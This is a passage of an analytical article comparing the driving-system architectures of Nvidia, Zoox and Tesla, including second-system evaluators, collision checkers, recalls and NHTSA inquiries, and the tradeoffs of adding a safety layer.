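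One remedy is for the car to stay stopped unless it has strong evidence that a bus is not loading children, just as Cruise's subsystem treated any small unidentified object as a person. This would cause some needless waiting behind parked buses, and a robotaxi that blocks a lane creates other problems. Waymo could also use information from outside the cameras, such as a signal from the bus. Or it could keep its cars away from known bus stops at pick-up times, which requires only a map and a clock. Neither of these last two measures would help with a ramp that a road crew closed an hour ago, unless the crew had a way to tell Waymo.

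## Nvidia, Zoox and Tesla: two driving systems or one

Waymo checks its learned driver with a validation layer, but little about that layer is public. Three other companies take different approaches. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the chipmaker Nvidia runs two driving systems side by side and chooses between them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has one system that drives and a simpler one that can overrule it. Tesla relies mainly on one end-to-end network.

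### Nvidia: a network, a classical system and an evaluator

Nvidia runs two driving systems in parallel. An end-to-end network does the core driving, and a classical system provides redundancy and "safety guardrails". The classical system handles perception, prediction and planning in separate steps, which engineers can test one at a time.

A program that Nvidia calls the policy and safety evaluator decides between them. The company has explained the selection rule only in outline, and the explanations differ:

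- Sarah Tariq, an Nvidia vice president, explained that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's, according to Robohorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026).
- Jensen Huang, the chief executive, described a test of confidence. When confidence is low, the evaluator goes back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system", as TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) quotes him.
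- A Quartz reporter who rode in the car wrote that it runs ten quick simulations of what might happen next and commits to a move when eight of them agree.

These could all be parts of one process, but each would fail differently. An evaluator that counts only the people it can detect would rate driving past a row of parked vans at 20 mph and at 30 mph as equally safe, and choose the more comfortable speed.

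A confidence test can catch only low-confidence mistakes. If nine out of ten of the network's dangerous mistakes come with high confidence, the test can prevent at most one in ten, however good the classical system is. Simulations help when it is unclear what a cyclist will do next, but if they all start from the same picture of the street, a pedestrian missing from that picture is missing from every simulation.

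During a filmed drive, Huang said of Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model, that "we don't know what it can't do", and gave this as the reason the classical system is so important (Hawkins, 2026, *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*). This is a good reason to have a second system, but it also makes the evaluator's job hard, because the evaluator has to recognise situations the network can't handle, and Nvidia can't list them in advance.

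The biggest unknown is whether the classical system can veto a path or only offer an alternative. If it can veto paths, the design would resemble Mobileye's guardian, and the car would take a dangerous path only if both systems were wrong about it. Otherwise, the evaluator could still give the highest score to a path that the classical system classifies as dangerous.

### What the two systems share

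The CLA has ten cameras, five radars and twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar. Nvidia does not say which of the two systems uses which sensors. If both depend mainly on the cameras, low sun could affect both at once, though the radars would give some protection.

The two systems also run on a single Orin chip, so a chip failure could stop both. According to Nvidia's safety report, the chip meets the strictest grade, ASIL D, for preventing design faults, but only ASIL B for managing random hardware faults.

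In the CLA, the driver is the backup for all of this. The feature is Level 2, so the driver supervises it and remains responsible throughout. Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, told Quartz that such a car is telling its driver "you cannot trust me". According to Nvidia, the system hands control back to the driver if it detects a failure.

Kani also said that Level 4 would need redundant sensors, including lidar, and more computing power than one Orin chip provides. So Nvidia doesn't treat the CLA's two systems as a substitute for a driver. But relying on the driver risks automation complacency, which the NTSB identified in Tempe.

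Huang claimed that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" was safety certified. The certificates and assessments that Nvidia lists cover its operating system, its chip, its development processes and the driving software's compliance with UN requirements for complex electronics. They are good evidence that the computer will run the software as designed, but they don't measure how often the network proposes a dangerous path or how often the evaluator accepts one.

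Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025. Nvidia presents the award as support for its design, but the rating covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping. It doesn't require testing how the evaluator chooses between two paths on a city street.

### Zoox: a second system that can overrule the first

Zoox gives its second system a narrower job. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a company text reposted by CleanTechnica, describes an extra collision-checking layer that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe or whether to intervene.

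The company's patents give more detail. King, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation*, describe these steps:

1. The main system sends the second system two trajectories, the one it prefers and a contingency such as a gentle stop.
2. The second system works out the car's position, detects objects and predicts their movement for itself.
3. It checks that each trajectory is recent, starts from where the car actually is, is physically possible and avoids those objects.
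4. If the preferred trajectory is valid, the car follows it. If it leads to an imminent collision, the car follows the contingency.
5. If the contingency also leads to a collision, the second system produces its own trajectory, for example by braking along the same path. If it can't find a valid one, the car brakes as hard as it can.

When a predicted collision is still some way off, the second system only warns the main one. *Perception Collision Avoidance* (King, Kling and colleagues, 2021) bases this choice on the time left before the car must brake. By the earlier calculation, a car at 30 mph has to decide to brake about 1.5 seconds before impact. If the second system detects a conflict four seconds ahead, the main system has up to 2.5 seconds to change its plan. This avoids some needless stops, but if the second system misjudges the last moment for braking, it will brake too late.

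After taking over, the second system can keep control until a remote operator releases it. This stops the car from switching back and forth between trajectories and lets a person look at the situation before the car drives on. Nobody had time to do that when Cruise's robotaxi pulled away after a twentieth of a second.

In this design, the second system has final control over what reaches the brakes and steering, so the main system's points for progress can't outweigh a collision warning, as they did in the AutoAgent0 tests.

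Zoox's patents show what it might build, and the system on its cars may differ. The patents allow for a second system that uses only lidar and radar and has no neural networks. But Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from September, describes one that combines "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning" and looks for near-collisions with obstacles along the car's intended path.

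The geometric part, like the lidar detector in Perception Simplex, can detect an object without identifying it. Deep learning may help the system ignore steam or spray, but it is harder to verify. It could also fail in the same situations as the main system if Zoox trains both on the same recordings.

### Where Zoox's cars fell short

In April 2024, two Zoox test cars with safety drivers on board braked too hard and were hit from behind by motorcycles. In Las Vegas, the software braked for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist behind was speeding up, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly from behind, and the software braked because it wrongly predicted a collision.

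NHTSA opened an investigation that May. Zoox argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was low. It updated the software during 2024 and reported no repeats, then filed a recall in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position".

Zoox's chronology doesn't identify which of its two systems braked, so these crashes can't be counted as failures of the collision checker. They do show that needless braking can endanger a motorcyclist behind the car, who has no airbag and little time to react.

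In its recall over an e-scooter rider who fell beside a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco in May 2025, Zoox mentions a "separate, parallel system" that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Zoox cites this system as one reason the car would not lose track of a fallen person at higher speeds without anyone noticing. In the May incident, however, the car still began to move after the scooter had hit it.

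Zoox doesn't say whether the detector registered that impact. Even if it did, an alert to remote staff would not by itself have held the brakes on. A rule that kept the car stopped after any impact until a person had checked it would have worked, even though the perception system had lost track of the rider. The collision checker might not have helped, because someone lying beside the car isn't necessarily in its path.

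In the summer of 2026, a Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas failed to detect thick smoke and drove into the scene of a fire. The company recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles, its fourth software recall in about 13 months, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). A collision checker is poorly suited to this problem because engineers have good reason to make it ignore smoke and steam, and a street next to a burning building may be physically clear. As with Waymo's closed ramps, some part of the system has to recognise the situation.

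Zoox decides whether a software version is safe enough by adding up the risks from its software, vehicles and operations. It expresses the total as expected miles per collision, injury and death. Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but The Next Web points out that Zoox has published neither its current figures nor a definition of "significantly".

The company told Axios that 3 million miles of driving had given it "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That is enough driving to check predictions about minor collisions, but it barely tests the prediction about deaths. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, they would be expected to have 0.03 in 3 million miles.

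Zoox acknowledges that such an average hardly reflects rare emergencies, so it keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human driver. This is sensible, and the collision checker is probably most valuable in such cases. To measure that value, Zoox would have to run the same emergencies with the checker switched off.

### Tesla: one network and one type of sensor

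Tesla uses only end-to-end networks, according to Hawkins, and relies on cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. These descriptions of the driving software don't establish whether the automatic emergency braking on Tesla's cars stays active while the network drives, or which command reaches the brakes if the two conflict. Both issues mattered in the Tempe crash.

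Emergency braking in a camera-only car has to use cameras, just as the driving network does. It might stop the car when the network has misjudged a clearly visible pedestrian. But if glare hides the pedestrian from the cameras, neither the network nor the emergency braking will detect the pedestrian.

In the cars Tesla sells to the public, the other safety layer is the driver, who has to supervise the system, called Full Self-Driving. Hawkins reports that it has covered more than 8.5 billion miles and has been implicated in incidents involving 23 injuries and at least two deaths. Those numbers don't give a crash rate for the network, because drivers have prevented an unknown number of crashes by taking over and the publicly known incidents are not a complete count.

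In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in conditions that reduced visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. A second program using the same cameras would help little in those conditions. Radar would help more, because it doesn't depend on light.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025. By October 2026 it operated in a few cities, sometimes with human safety monitors (Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones*, 2026). One of its vehicles, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over if the driving system fails.

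| NHTSA's robotaxi inquiries | What NHTSA is examining | Status in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| School zones | A petition, with videos, claiming that Cybercabs and Model Ys drive too fast in active school zones. It covers about 1,000 vehicles | Under evaluation, with no decision on whether to open a full investigation |
| Cybercab certification | The process and data that Tesla used to certify the car itself | Under investigation |

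If the claim about school zones is correct, the network may be misreading the limits, or it may have learned to speed from human drivers. A collision checker wouldn't correct either mistake while the road ahead was clear, but a separate speed cap that used a map and the school's timetable could. The cap would matter a great deal if a child ran out, because with a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs 6.6 m to stop from 15 mph and 14.5 m from 25 mph.

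### The case for one network

When separate modules pass information to one another, some of it gets lost. For example, in Cruise's crash, the label "side impact" left out how weak the evidence for it was. An end-to-end network doesn't have to discard such information between steps. Nvidia similarly warns that separate components can introduce inefficiencies and errors, even though it keeps a classical system in the car.

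A single network also needs no arbitration, so it avoids conflicts like those in AutoAgent0 and the simulated systems from IEE. Developers can train all of it towards one objective, but if that objective is wrong, no other part of the car has a different one.

The strongest practical argument for a single network is the harm that a second system can do. Let *h* be the number of injuries it prevents per million miles, *n* the number of needless hard stops it makes and *q* the chance that such a stop injures someone. Then

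net injuries prevented = *h* − *nq*

Suppose that, per million miles, the second system prevents one injury but makes 100 needless hard stops, and one in 200 of those stops injures someone. It then causes half an injury for each one it prevents, so it is worth having. Now suppose the developer retrains the network, and it makes only a third as many of the mistakes that the second system can correct. The second system then prevents a third of an injury per million miles but still causes half of one, so it causes more injuries than it prevents.

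A safety layer that helps an immature driver can therefore make a good one less safe. The developer could make the layer more selective, but would first have to measure *h* and *n* again. The numbers here are invented. Waymo's cars are less likely than human-driven cars to be hit from behind, so a separate layer doesn't have to cause many dangerous stops.

### The case for two systems

A second system can catch the first one's mistakes unless the same cause makes both fail. The benefit can be large even if the two systems share some failures, as in the earlier voting example.

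Engineers can also verify the classical system. Huang argues that pure end-to-end models are difficult to verify, whereas a classical system follows established engineering processes. He is right, but the verification covers only what the classical system does. If the evaluator usually chooses the network's path, the classical system protects people only when the evaluator switches to it or lets it veto the network.

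In August 2026, Waymo made the broadest case for extra safeguards. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car can't "hit refresh" after a mistake. He said Waymo had tried end-to-end networks on their own and found them not safe enough for a fleet of its size. It had also found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed, he said.

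These claims concern two separate questions, how many kinds of sensor a car needs and how many systems should evaluate its path. An end-to-end network can use lidar, and a camera-only car can run a separate validation layer. Better visibility with three sensors is therefore a reason to add sensors, but it doesn't show that a validation layer works.

Thirumalai's claim about end-to-end systems is relevant to the second question, but Axios reports no test results to support it. Waymo may have found a limit of end-to-end systems in general, or only of the networks it had built.

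Axios carried no reply from Tesla, but Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had made the opposite argument about sensors on X in August 2025. He wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because it is unclear which sensor to trust when they disagree with the cameras. This is a real problem, and braking at every disagreement would cause many needless stops. But removing the radar also removes a warning that the cameras may be wrong. A car could slow down moderately when the sensors disagree while it gathers more evidence.

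Each company's position suits its business. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing and data. Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar, so conceding that they need it would be expensive. Nvidia sells the computers that carmakers would need to run two systems and process more sensor data. These interests are a reason to ask for measurements, though they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

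### What a fair comparison would need

The public figures don't show whether two driving systems are safer than one. Nvidia tested its system against Tesla's, and one of its executives told Hawkins that the number of driver takeovers was comparable, with each system sometimes doing better, but Nvidia gave no figures. Drivers also take over for many reasons besides danger, and both cars had a human driver who could prevent the worst outcomes.

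NHTSA had recorded 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, according to The Next Web. Over Zoox's 3 million miles, that is one collision about every 24,000 miles, but the mileage figure dates from August, and the count includes collisions regardless of fault. Waymo's record is much larger and includes a careful comparison with human drivers, but its sensors, maps, streets and remote staff differ from Tesla's and Zoox's. Even a perfect comparison of the three companies' crash rates wouldn't show how much a second driving system contributes.

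The simulator tests by Terrosi and colleagues and in AutoAgent0 come closer to isolating the effect of a safety layer, because they ran the same driver with and without one. But those drivers crashed far more often than a robotaxi does, so the layer had much more to correct.

Nvidia, Zoox or Waymo could run the same test with its current software by replaying recorded emergencies and ordinary trips with the second system on and off, then counting the collisions prevented and the needless stops. Tesla could do the equivalent by adding an independent checker to its network in simulation, first with cameras alone and then with radar. That would separate the benefit of a second system from the benefit of a second type of sensor.
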